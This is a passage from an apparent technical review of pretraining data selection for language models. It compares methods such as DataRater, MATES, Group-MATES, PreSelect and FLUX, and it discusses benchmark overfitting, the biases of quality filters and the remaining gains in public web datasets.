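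A developer who trains only one such model therefore uses more compute overall, while training two saves about 17%. For a run that needs ten times as much compute, meta-training would add only about 6%, but nobody knows whether filtering would still save as much, because the experiments stop at 1 billion parameters. The reported savings also exclude cases where the filtered model never matched the unfiltered one, as happened on some measures with C4.

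### Why raters are hard to train and reuse

Calian and colleagues trained a separate rater for each dataset. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, point out that nobody had shown that such a rater transfers to unseen data. They also note that meta-training DataRater took 64 of Google's TPU chips, which is more than most academic groups have.

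Part of the trouble may be that one document can gain weight only if others lose it. Du and colleagues analysed a related method in which, as in the formula above, a document gains weight only if its value exceeds the weighted average. Suppose three documents have values of 3, 2 and 0. With equal weights the average is 1.67, so the second document gains weight. Once the first document has 80% of the weight and the others have 10% each, the average is 2.6, so the second document loses weight. Eventually nearly all the weight goes to one document, and the scores no longer separate useful text from useless text.

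Their proof applies when the documents' values stay fixed, but in DataRater the values change because the inner models keep learning. Still, the proof would explain why the choice of checkpoint mattered in DataRater's meta-training. To avoid the problem, Du and colleagues train the network to predict each document's value directly, so that one document's score does not depend on the others. They tested this on fine-tuning, where it transferred between datasets, but not on pretraining.

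*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) analyses another obstacle, the low signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient that trains the scoring network. A single score per document can also hide the fact that a document helps one skill but harms another. When *SkillRater* (2026) applied DataRater to a mix of images and text, the gains were limited, and the model was worse at reading text in images than one trained on unfiltered data.

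### MATES updates its predictions during training

DataRater gives a document the same score throughout training, although its value changes as the model learns. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, instead update the scores several times in a single run. Their runs had 50,000 steps and used about 26 billion tokens from C4. The model trained on random text for the first 10,000 steps, after which the program did the following every 10,000 steps:

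1. It copied the current model, trained the copy for one step on a single document, and measured the copy's loss on LAMBADA. It repeated this for a sample of documents, always starting from the same model.
2. It trained BERT-base, an older language model with 110 million parameters, to predict these losses from the documents' text.
3. It used BERT to score the pool and selected a fifth of the documents for the next 10,000 steps. The selection was partly random, to keep the text varied.

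This method measures the effect of a training step directly, so it doesn't need a Taylor expansion or second derivatives. Measuring a whole corpus this way would be too slow, so BERT estimates the effect of the documents that weren't measured.

A 410-million-parameter model trained on selected text averaged 45.8% on nine tasks, compared with 44.5% for one trained on random text. With 1 billion parameters, the averages were 47.5% and 46.4%. Both gains are small, and the gain at the smaller size is about twice the standard error expected from the limited number of test questions.

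Yu and colleagues found that MATES reached a given accuracy with less than half the compute of random selection, even counting the compute used for selection. Selection took 21.7% of the total compute for the smaller model and 11.5% for the larger one.

Yu and colleagues found that the predictor worked better when they updated it during training. When they fitted BERT to a single checkpoint and never updated it, the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects stayed below 0.5. With regular updates, the correlation reached about 0.7 after 40,000 steps. The fixed predictors also led to lower accuracy, especially early in training. Updating every 2,500 or 5,000 steps was no better than every 10,000, so which text is useful seems to change fairly slowly. Always taking the highest-scoring documents, with no randomness, lowered average accuracy from 45.8% to 45.2%.

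### Group-MATES values documents in combination

MATES adds up the effects of documents as though they were independent. If two guides to mending a puncture are both helpful, it may select both, even though the second teaches the model little after the first. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, extended MATES to take such overlaps into account. Their method, Group-MATES, trains a copy of the model on one document and then on another, and measures the total fall in loss on 128 examples from FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks. An embedding model learns to predict this total for a pair of documents with the formula

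value of the pair = I₁ + α × (1 − s/β) × I₂

I₁ and I₂ are the predicted values of the two documents on their own, and s is the similarity of their embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1. The numbers α and β start at 1 and change during training.

Suppose α and β are both 1, and the puncture guides have values of 0.5 and 0.4 and a similarity of 0.9. Adding the values would give the pair a score of 0.9, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.54. The better guide and an unrelated page with a value of 0.2 would score 0.7, so Group-MATES would choose the unrelated page over the second guide.

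If s is negative, the formula gives a pair of documents a higher value than the sum of their individual values. Yu and colleagues found a real pair like this, in which one document solved an equation using the greatest common divisor and the other defined the term. Their model predicted overlap between documents well but often missed pairs that strongly helped each other.

To save time, the program groups the corpus into 10,000 clusters and selects within each one. It picks documents one at a time, using the pair formula to compare each candidate with those already chosen.

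The baseline was random selection from the already filtered DCLM-Baseline. The table shows Core scores from the first version of the paper.

| Selection method | 412 million parameters, 32.8 billion tokens | 1.4 billion parameters, 28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| MATES | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

Without the similarity term, the smaller model scored 22.7, so accounting for overlaps produced more than a third of the gain over random selection. With the larger model, Group-MATES scored only 0.4 points higher than MATES.

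The final version, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, adds a model with 3 billion parameters. It reports relative gains of 3.5% to 9.4% over random selection and up to a 1.75-fold reduction in the tokens needed to reach a given score. That reduction doesn't account for the compute used for selection, which added 14% to pretraining compute in the first version's smaller experiment. If the 1.75-fold reduction applied there, total compute would fall by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5, depending on whether a shorter run also needed less selection.

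### PreSelect uses models that already exist

In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) obtain their training signal without training any language model. Their method, PreSelect, is based on the observation that better models consistently have lower losses on some text, while on other text loss is a poor indicator of ability. They hypothesize that the text on which loss best predicts ability is also the best text to learn from.

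They took six Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and ranked them by their average score on 12 benchmarks. For each document, they computed every model's loss per character and compared the models in pairs:

predictive strength = pairs in which the better model has the lower loss / all pairs

Six models form 15 pairs. If the better model has the lower loss on a document in 12 of them, the document's predictive strength is 0.8. A page of random characters would score about 0.5, since the better model would have the lower loss in only about half the pairs.

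Shum and colleagues computed this for 900,000 documents, 300 from each of 3,000 common websites. They then trained a fastText classifier, using about 200,000 of the highest-scoring documents as positive examples and the same number of the lowest-scoring as negatives. They used the classifier to select 10% of a pool already filtered with the RefinedWeb rules and deduplicated. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks for models with 1 billion parameters.

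| Training text | Tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 billion | 28.1% |
| Random | 300 billion | 31.3% |
| DCLM classifier | 30 billion | 31.2% |
| DCLM classifier | 90 billion | 32.6% |
| PreSelect | 30 billion | 33.4% |

PreSelect did better on average with a tenth of the tokens, but the model trained on 300 billion random tokens still scored higher on LAMBADA, with 27.6% against 23.5%. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 39.5% with PreSelect, 37.8% with the DCLM classifier and 34.7% with random selection.

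The tenfold saving counts only training tokens. Running fastText over the pool takes very little compute, but running six large models over the 900,000 documents takes a lot. The six models have at least 100 billion parameters in total, and the documents hold roughly 0.8 billion tokens, assuming they match the pool's average length of about 3,500 characters. Scoring them would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, nearly as much as the 1.8 × 10²⁰ needed to train the 1-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. Including the scoring, the estimated compute multiplier for a single run is about 5. It approaches 10 for developers who reuse the scorer, which Shum and colleagues have published.

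PreSelect also favoured some text that many developers would want to exclude. It raised Wikipedia's share of the text from 0.36% to 3.12%, but also raised the share of Literotica, an erotic fiction site, from 0.06% to 0.45%. Two other sites with sexual stories were among PreSelect's 15 largest sources.

### Comparing the signals, costs and weaknesses

The reported speed-ups use different baselines and count different costs, so they do not rank the methods.

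| Method | Signal | Baseline | Speed-up | Selection costs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataRater | Held-out loss after two weighted updates | Same dataset, unfiltered | Up to 1.9 in compute | Scoring, but not meta-training |
| MATES | LAMBADA loss after one step | Random text from C4 | Over 2 in compute | All |
| Group-MATES | FLAN loss after training on a pair | Random text from DCLM-Baseline | Up to 1.75 in tokens | None |
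| PreSelect | Loss rankings of six existing models | Random text from rule-filtered web pages | 10 in tokens | None |

Group-MATES has the smallest number in the table but started from the most heavily filtered text. PreSelect's tenfold figure comes from a comparison with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, or 300 tokens per parameter. Extra training adds little at that stage, so matching even a modest gain in accuracy would take a very large number of additional tokens.

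Shum and colleagues compared PreSelect with MATES on the same dataset, C4, using about 25 billion training tokens. Over eight tasks, models with 1 billion parameters averaged 46.8% with PreSelect, 45.8% with MATES and 44.7% with randomly selected text. They took the MATES and random results from the MATES paper, so differences in training or testing could account for some of the gap.

PreSelect is the easiest to adopt for a developer with one run to train, because its scorer already exists. But it can learn only from differences between the six Llama models. If all six are equally bad at something, their losses cannot be used to identify text that would help a model learn it. The models also differ greatly in size, so text may score highly partly because large models predict it better for reasons unrelated to the benchmarks.

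MATES and Group-MATES select data using measurements from the model being trained, so they don't depend on older models, but each new run needs new measurements. DataRater takes the most computation to set up and makes most sense for someone who will train many models on one poorly filtered dataset. All four methods also depend on the text or benchmarks used to define a good result.

Improvements in gradient computation may reduce the need for a predictor. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) scores candidate documents at every training step, using the ghost dot-product and compressing gradients into short vectors. It also adjusts the scores for the optimizer. The scoring adds 4.7% to the compute. When trained on FineWeb, GPT-2 XL scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher across 10 benchmarks than with random selection, and it matched random selection's performance with an eighth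 of the computation.

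## How the choice of test decides which documents count as bad

MATES measured loss on LAMBADA to learn which documents help, and Group-MATES used instruction tasks from FLAN. Both would have chosen different text with other tests. The text a quality classifier selects depends in the same way on its positive examples.

### One document with two values

Suppose a corpus contains a forum thread in which football fans argue about a referee, the thread's gradient is (2, −1), and the learning rate is 0.1. If the validation set consists of forum posts and has the gradient (1, 0.5), the dot product is 1.5 and the thread's first-order value is +0.15. If the validation set consists of exam questions and has the gradient (0.5, 2), the dot product is −1 and the value is −0.10.

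Most validation sets mix several kinds of text. If forum posts make up a share p of the set and exam questions the rest, the thread's value is 0.15p − 0.10(1 − p). A filter that deletes text with negative value would therefore delete the thread if forum posts made up less than 40% of the set. In the Pile experiment, the validation set had the Pile's own mix of sources, which may be why some of the deleted text looked normal.

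The ranking of whole datasets can also depend on how they are used. DCLM's data is much better than FineWeb-Edu for training, but *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) found FineWeb-Edu slightly better for retrieval. When an already trained model retrieved ten documents for each MMLU question, it scored 75.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 74.5% with DCLM.

### Early evidence that stricter filters can backfire

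Developers used to assume that a stricter filter always left better text. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this with the method OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a classifier combined with a random threshold, and took the positive examples from OpenWebText2. Gao made six 40-gigabyte training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of the crawled documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. The sets were the same size, so strictness changed only which text the model saw.

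As the filter got stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Some tasks were too noisy to show a trend, but on almost all 13 the strictest filter was not the best. GPT-3's filter was stricter than any of these, discarding about 98.7% of documents.

Gao suggests that the cause is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. The classifier's score rises with quality, but also with superficial resemblance to OpenWebText2. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and an unrelated style bonus, both normally distributed with the same spread. A page that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better in quality, and the other point comes from style.

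This simple version of the law explains why gains shrink but not why accuracy falls, since pages with higher scores are still better on average. The fall must have another cause, such as the loss of whole kinds of text. To look for such a loss, Gao trained a second classifier to recognise book-like text. The share of this text stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts started to disappear even earlier. Accuracy on the related benchmarks fell somewhat later than the share of matching text, so the timing agrees only approximately.

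In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) found a more direct conflict between two tests. They used a 125-million-parameter reference model to score how predictable each document was, kept half of each dataset, and trained 1-billion-parameter models. The least predictable half worked best for the Pile, while the middle half worked best for Dolma, which is mostly web text. The table compares perplexity on held-out text from the original dataset with average accuracy on 33 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

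| Training text | Perplexity (lower is better) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, all | 7.83 | 13.73 |
| The Pile, least predictable half | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, all | 13.53 | 13.84 |
| Dolma, middle half | 14.33 | 15.35 |

Pruning worsened perplexity by 9% on the Pile and 6% on Dolma but raised the task score on both. The pruned Pile model reached the unpruned model's task score with 1.31 times fewer steps. Excluding the compute used for scoring, this filter's compute multiplier is about 1.3 when measured by task score and below 1 when measured by perplexity. Someone who judged filters only by loss on the Pile, as Wang and colleagues did, would have rejected this one.

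Ankner and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge pruning by downstream tasks, because a pruned dataset no longer has the same distribution as the held-out text. But the results also depended on the task. In 3-billion-parameter models trained on the Pile, pruning raised the language understanding score from 39.1 to 43.3 and lowered the symbolic problem solving score from 4.9 to 2.9.

Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with QuRating, a method that uses a language model's ratings of text. Selecting documents for their writing style gave the lowest perplexity but little improvement on downstream tasks.

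### Why a classifier can move training text away from its own positive examples

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a model trained on web pages selected by a quality classifier often becomes worse at predicting the classifier's positive examples. Many developers assume that the classifier works by finding pages like those examples, but if it did, the model should become better at predicting them.

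They filtered RedPajama-V2, a pool of 32 trillion tokens, with several classifiers, each trained with different positive examples. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens of the selected text. Each classifier selected enough text that no model had to train on the same text twice.

Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a classifier with mathematical web pages as its positive examples, where the strictest filter lowered accuracy. With stricter filtering, loss on the positive examples fell at first and then rose, except when those examples were ARC-Easy questions. When they came from OpenOrca (instructions with answers) or KnowledgePile, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting them than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

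The explanation lies in what the classifier's score measures. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_pool(x))

where p_good and p_pool are the probabilities of finding x among the positive examples and in the pool. The score depends only on the ratio of the two, so a document ranks highly if it is much more common among the positive examples than in the pool, even if it is rare in both. The following invented numbers show the consequence.

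| Kind of text | Share of positive examples | Share of pool | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 0.98 |
| Chatty explanations | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| Everything else | 0% | 79.5% | 0 | 0 |

A filter that keeps the top 20.5% of the pool keeps the worked solutions and chatty explanations and removes everything else, so the loss on the positive examples falls. A filter that keeps only the top 0.5% leaves just the worked solutions. The model then never trains on chatty explanations, which make up 70% of the positive examples, and its loss on them rises. If the benchmark resembles worked solutions, accuracy can keep improving as the filter gets stricter.

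Nait Saada and colleagues call this an implicit filtering of the positive examples. To test this, they split KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also closest to ARC-Easy in embedding space. Further training a larger, already trained model on that part alone improved its performance on ARC-Easy, but further training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

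They also tried to match the positive examples directly by sampling clusters of web text in the right proportions. With OpenOrca as the positive examples, this method gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but lower accuracy on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy questions as the positive examples, direct matching improved accuracy, as expected when the examples and the test are the same.

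Another of their results is less convincing. They used a classifier to select 20% of the pool, then trained a second classifier with that selection as its new positive examples. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20% directly. They take this as evidence that filtered text can be better than the high-quality text used to train the filter. But the "high-quality" text here was itself a fifth of a web crawl, so the model trained on the top 1% may have done better simply because its data was filtered much more strictly.

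Their most useful contribution may be a test of quality that doesn't use benchmarks. A clean dataset is better "data-conditioned" than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean text predicts the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text itself. With perfect training this couldn't happen, so when it does, the clean text must be easier to learn from.

They first applied the test to artificial junk, made by shuffling the words in some documents. Training on less shuffled text usually improved predictions of more shuffled text. This pattern did not hold for text sorted by the OpenOrca classifier. Models trained on average-scoring text predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those parts, possibly because average text is more varied.

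By this standard, the filter that Wang and colleagues used on the Pile did better than a typical quality classifier, at least in a very short training run. Training on the filtered data lowered the loss on ordinary Pile text, including the kinds of text the filter had removed.

### Classifiers that reward length and style

A score that reflects any difference between the positive examples and the web will also reflect differences unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that their classifier treated shortness as a sign of quality. Removing the shortest positive examples didn't solve the problem, which disappeared only when the negative examples were short too.

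Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested style more directly in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a large language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and the other two averages rose by more. According to the paper's abstract, rewriting reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision for about 7% of documents. At the usual threshold of 3, the detailed results show 6% for that classifier and just over 7% for one of Nvidia's. The filter normally keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb, so even 6% is a lot of additional text.

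The experiment shows only that the classifier responds strongly to presentation, which a spammer could exploit. It doesn't show that the newly accepted pages are bad training text, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train models on the rewritten pages. Having a language model reorganise a messy page may make it easier to learn from, and some developers rewrite web text for this reason.

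Part of the problem comes from the ratings that the classifier learned to imitate. Three people rated each of 100 documents by the same criteria as the language model, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. But the sample consisted of the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

### Whose writing and which subjects filters remove

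A filter that selects for one style of writing also favours the people who write that way. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier, with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as positive examples, and applied it to articles from US school newspapers. The study found, as summarised in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), that such filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

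In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. An automatic classifier found it in 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-V2, about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose educational filter cut the share to about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. Of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

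The automatic classifier makes many mistakes, though. When native speakers checked the texts it had picked out in C4, they found features of African American Language in only 23% to 45% of them, and the share was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the remaining texts were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from filters removing real junk.

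Filters for harmful content also have biases. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined web-crawl sentences flagged by at least one of four such filters. A blocklist of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text they reviewed, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which automatic systems disagreed, so this isn't an error rate for the whole web.

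The choice of test affects subjects as well as writers. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) divided Amazon's private web corpus into 200 quality levels and labelled the documents by other properties, such as how quickly their content goes out of date. "Evergreen" text from levels 191 to 199 was better for coding and reasoning than everything in the top level, so a single quality score had ranked these documents too low for those purposes.

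They also tried keeping only text that isn't tied to a particular culture or place, which improved mathematics and coding but slightly raised the loss on MMLU. They attribute the rise to MMLU's questions on law, social science and regional history, which depend on some of the local text that the filter removed. A developer might therefore count that text as bad when building a coding model but want to keep it when building a legal assistant.

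### The case for choosing a target openly

Some researchers see nothing wrong with fitting data to a target. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that every selection method has a target, even if unstated. The developers of DCLM, for example, tried several sets of positive examples and kept the one with the best benchmark scores. A mathematical proof, a poem and a news article cannot be sensibly ranked without a purpose. If the target represents what users need, matching it is the aim of filtering.

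With the paper's method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), researchers explicitly choose a target benchmark. BETR ranks a sample of web documents by similarity to each of the benchmark's training questions and scores each document by its best rank. A fastText classifier then learns to predict which documents score highly. The table shows the accuracy of models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 140 billion tokens, for different target benchmarks.

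| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Choosing training text to suit a single benchmark narrows what the model does well. A model trained on text chosen for HellaSwag scores barely above chance on MMLU, while one trained on text chosen for all ten benchmarks does fairly well on each.

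Even a group of ten benchmarks can be too narrow a target. In longer runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, a model trained on text chosen for the ten averaged 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for one trained on DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other benchmarks, it scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for DCLM-Baseline. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law. When they chose text for the 39 instead, the model scored 46.4 on those and 65.0 on the original ten, so choosing text for a varied set of benchmarks also worked on tests outside that set. The comparison slightly favours DCLM-Baseline, because the 39 benchmarks come from the same collection that DCLM's developers used for evaluation.

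Different sets of documents can produce good results. DCLM-Baseline and the selection aimed at the 39 benchmarks performed almost equally well on both groups of tests, although they shared only 32% of their documents. This makes it hard to argue that the documents found in only one of the two were simply bad.

The argument for explicit targets is strongest when a developer knows what a model is for. A company that needs a model to sort medical records doesn't need it to write good dialogue. The argument is weaker for a general assistant, because nobody can list all its uses in advance and benchmarks cover only some of them. Even then, an explicit target lets others see what it leaves out.

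### Telling general improvement from narrow fitting

The most informative measurement is accuracy on tests that played no part in choosing the data. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, show how much it can reveal. They selected text purely by how well its word frequencies matched a group of seven benchmarks, using the cross-entropy

H = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w), summed over the benchmark's words w

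where Q(w) is a word's frequency in the benchmarks and P(w) its frequency in the training text. For example, if a benchmark contained only the words "mass" (75%) and "goal" (25%), a corpus with the same proportions would have a cross-entropy of 0.81 bits, and a corpus with the proportions reversed would have 1.60.

This measure ignores word order, facts and reasoning. Even so, as the researchers kept smaller and smaller shares of DCLM's data, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose at every step, by about 14 percentage points per bit. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks fluctuated around its starting value. Each model trained on 70 billion tokens, and every run was repeated with three seeds, so the contrast is unlikely to be chance. The first seven benchmarks alone would have suggested a general gain in quality.

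Running the same selector with a different target test is a useful control. If each version improves only the test it targeted, the selector is fitting the data to that test. If all versions also improve the same set of tests that none of them targeted, they are probably removing text that helps with almost nothing.

Measuring loss separately on several kinds of text can reveal harm that benchmarks miss. A single average over all text would be less useful, because an improvement on encyclopaedia articles could hide worse results on conversations. *DAiSy* (2026), a method that selects documents during training, used FineWeb-Edu text as its target. Benchmark scores improved although the target contained no benchmark questions, and loss on general FineWeb text rose only slightly. Selecting documents by similarity to the target raised that loss much more.

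Researchers also need to check for leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that DCLM's classifier places every sample from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in its top 5%. If copies of these questions are on the web, keeping only the top 5% of documents makes each copy about 20 times as common in the training text. In the BETR experiments, removing leaked test questions and retraining lowered average accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.3%.

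Finally, researchers can train a model on the selected text and test it on the text that the filter rejected. If it predicts that text better than a model trained on the unfiltered pool, the filter has made learning easier in general. If it does worse, the result is harder to interpret, because a higher loss on spam doesn't affect users, but a higher loss on forum posts or regional news may matter a great deal. Researchers should therefore measure the loss separately for each kind of rejected text.

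## How much public datasets can still be improved

The 16% of sequences that In-Run Data Shapley marked as slowing training came from the Pile, which EleutherAI released at the end of 2020. Developers have since released larger, better-filtered public datasets. Researchers estimate how much these can still be improved by training the same model on a respected dataset and on a newer one. In 2026 such comparisons still showed large gains, although some depend on which test is used.

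### Gains from data and from models, 2019 to 2025

A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 partly because of its training text and partly because of its recipe, meaning everything else about how it is built and trained, such as the architecture, optimizer and learning rate schedule. Patel and Han (2026) separated the two effects in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose a recipe and a public corpus to represent each year, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and corpus at several compute budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

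The training recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. Ultra-FineWeb, from the end of the period, draws on crawls of the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model. The results cover combinations of recipe and corpus, so readers can separate the effect of newer text from the effect of a newer recipe.

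Patel and Han evaluated the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. Loss would have been a poor measure because each model has an advantage on text that resembles its own corpus. Benchmark scores vary more by chance than loss does, so Patel and Han trained models with several random seeds.

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. Over six years, this averages to a gain of about 51% a year from data and 24% from recipes. If the two multiply, a model with the newest recipe and corpus needs about 1/44 of the compute to match the performance of one with the oldest.

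Patel and Han also found that the gains from a better corpus and a better recipe hardly depend on each other. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each corpus and each recipe explained 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. The remaining 12% includes chance differences between runs and any real interaction between corpus and recipe.

The multipliers are less exact than they look, because converting a score into compute magnifies small errors. If ten times as much compute adds ten points to the score, an error of one point changes the multiplier by a factor of about 1.26, so a multiplier of 12.0 could be anywhere from 9.5 to 15.

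Filtering accounts for only part of the 12.0, since newer corpora also come from broader crawls and better extraction programs. The newer corpora are larger too, but that probably mattered little. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less text than even OpenWebText contains. Most of the gain must therefore come from which text the corpora contain.

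Some of that gain may come from a better fit to the test, since the FineWeb and DCLM filters were tuned on benchmarks much like those in OLMES, while OpenWebText, assembled in 2019, was not. Patel and Han raise a different concern, that their models are tiny. They expect better data to matter less in large models, and they point out that many new recipes mainly contributed by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment at this scale can't measure.

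### FLUX and its comparison with DCLM

The multiplier of 12.0 covers six years of progress, and DCLM's data already reflects most of it. *FLUX* (2026), from a team at BluBridge that also made Blu-WERP, describes a pipeline meant to improve on DCLM. The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens from each pipeline. The DCLM model finished with an average of 50.48% on nine benchmarks. The FLUX model reached that average after 39 billion tokens, using 34.4% less compute, and finished at 51.92%. The compute multiplier is therefore about 1.5.

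That comparison favours FLUX. Its final step keeps a document if either DCLM's fastText classifier or a second fastText classifier accepts it. The team trained the second with the BETR method, targeting the same nine benchmarks that make up the average, and chose the classifiers' thresholds based on that average. Text chosen with BETR for ten benchmarks had done worse than DCLM-Baseline on 39 others, so a test on other benchmarks might have reduced or reversed FLUX's lead.

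On MMLU alone, the FLUX model scored 32.14% and the DCLM model 31.98%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the 0.16-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The stages before the classifiers give a fairer idea of how much public datasets can still be improved. In models with 530 million parameters, the average score rose from 41.2 after text extraction to 42.4 after rules, 45.5 after deduplication and 48.2 after the classifiers, which accounted for about 40% of the total rise. Without any classifier, FLUX's text still scored about one point higher than DCLM's, and there was 10% more of it. The team probably judged its rules by the same benchmarks, but deleting menu lines can hardly tailor the text to exam questions.

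### Generative curation

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) takes a more radical approach than FLUX, which rearranges familiar tools. Its method, GC-LLM, gives a large language model the raw code of each web page and a plain-English specification of what makes useful training text. The model either turns the page into clean text or discards it.

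GC-LLM replaces both the extraction program and the filters, so it can use the meaning of the text to decide which parts of a page to keep and whether to accept the page at all. With the blog post about mending a puncture, it could drop the cookie notice, keep the author's list of tools, and accept the post despite its short lines and unusual style.

GC-LLM produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline from the same pool of Common Crawl pages, and 1.3 times as many as the pipeline behind Nemotron-CC, a large dataset from Nvidia. The first ratio is high mostly because DCLM filters so strictly, so the second is a better guide to how much usable text the least strict earlier pipelines had missed.

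Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on each dataset and compared their bits per byte on two evaluation suites. Bits per byte is a form of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = total loss over the text / (number of bytes × ln 2)

For example, a model with an average loss of 2.0 per token, on text with four bytes per token, has 2.0 / (4 × 0.693) = 0.72 bits per byte. The models trained on GC-LLM's text had lower bits per byte than those trained on either of the other datasets, by up to 12.9%. In the example, a 12.9% reduction would lower the loss per token from 2.0 to 1.74.

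A lower loss may not bring an equally large gain in accuracy. A comparison in bits per byte also tends to favour a broad dataset over one like DCLM's, which its developers filtered for benchmark scores. If any of the training runs were long enough to repeat DCLM's text, part of the gain came from having more text.

The main obstacle to using GC-LLM on the whole web is the compute it requires. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to read the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool. That is more than three times the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Raw web pages would take even more because they include layout code.

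Liang therefore trained small models to imitate GC-LLM's decisions and combined them into GC-Cascade, which consists of a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. In a cascade, the fastest model can classify the easy cases, so the slower ones have less text to process. Even running the BERT model on every token of DCLM-Pool would take less than 1% of the compute that the 8-billion-parameter model would need.

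GC-Cascade agrees with GC-LLM on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. How impressive this is depends on how many pages GC-LLM discards. If it discarded 90% of them, a program that discarded everything would agree with it 90% of the time.

The test on trained models is more convincing. In models with 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, the cascade's text lowered the best observed bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1%. The small classifier therefore produced better training text than the large model it imitates. One possible reason is that the classifier smooths over the large model's inconsistent decisions. Another is that it gives each page a score, which lets the developer choose a stricter threshold.

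Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the code and models needed to reproduce it. Atlantic-CC is about 4.5 times the size of DCLM-Baseline. FineWeb is only slightly smaller, at 15 trillion tokens, but it contains many pages repeated across crawls.

### Overlap among open datasets

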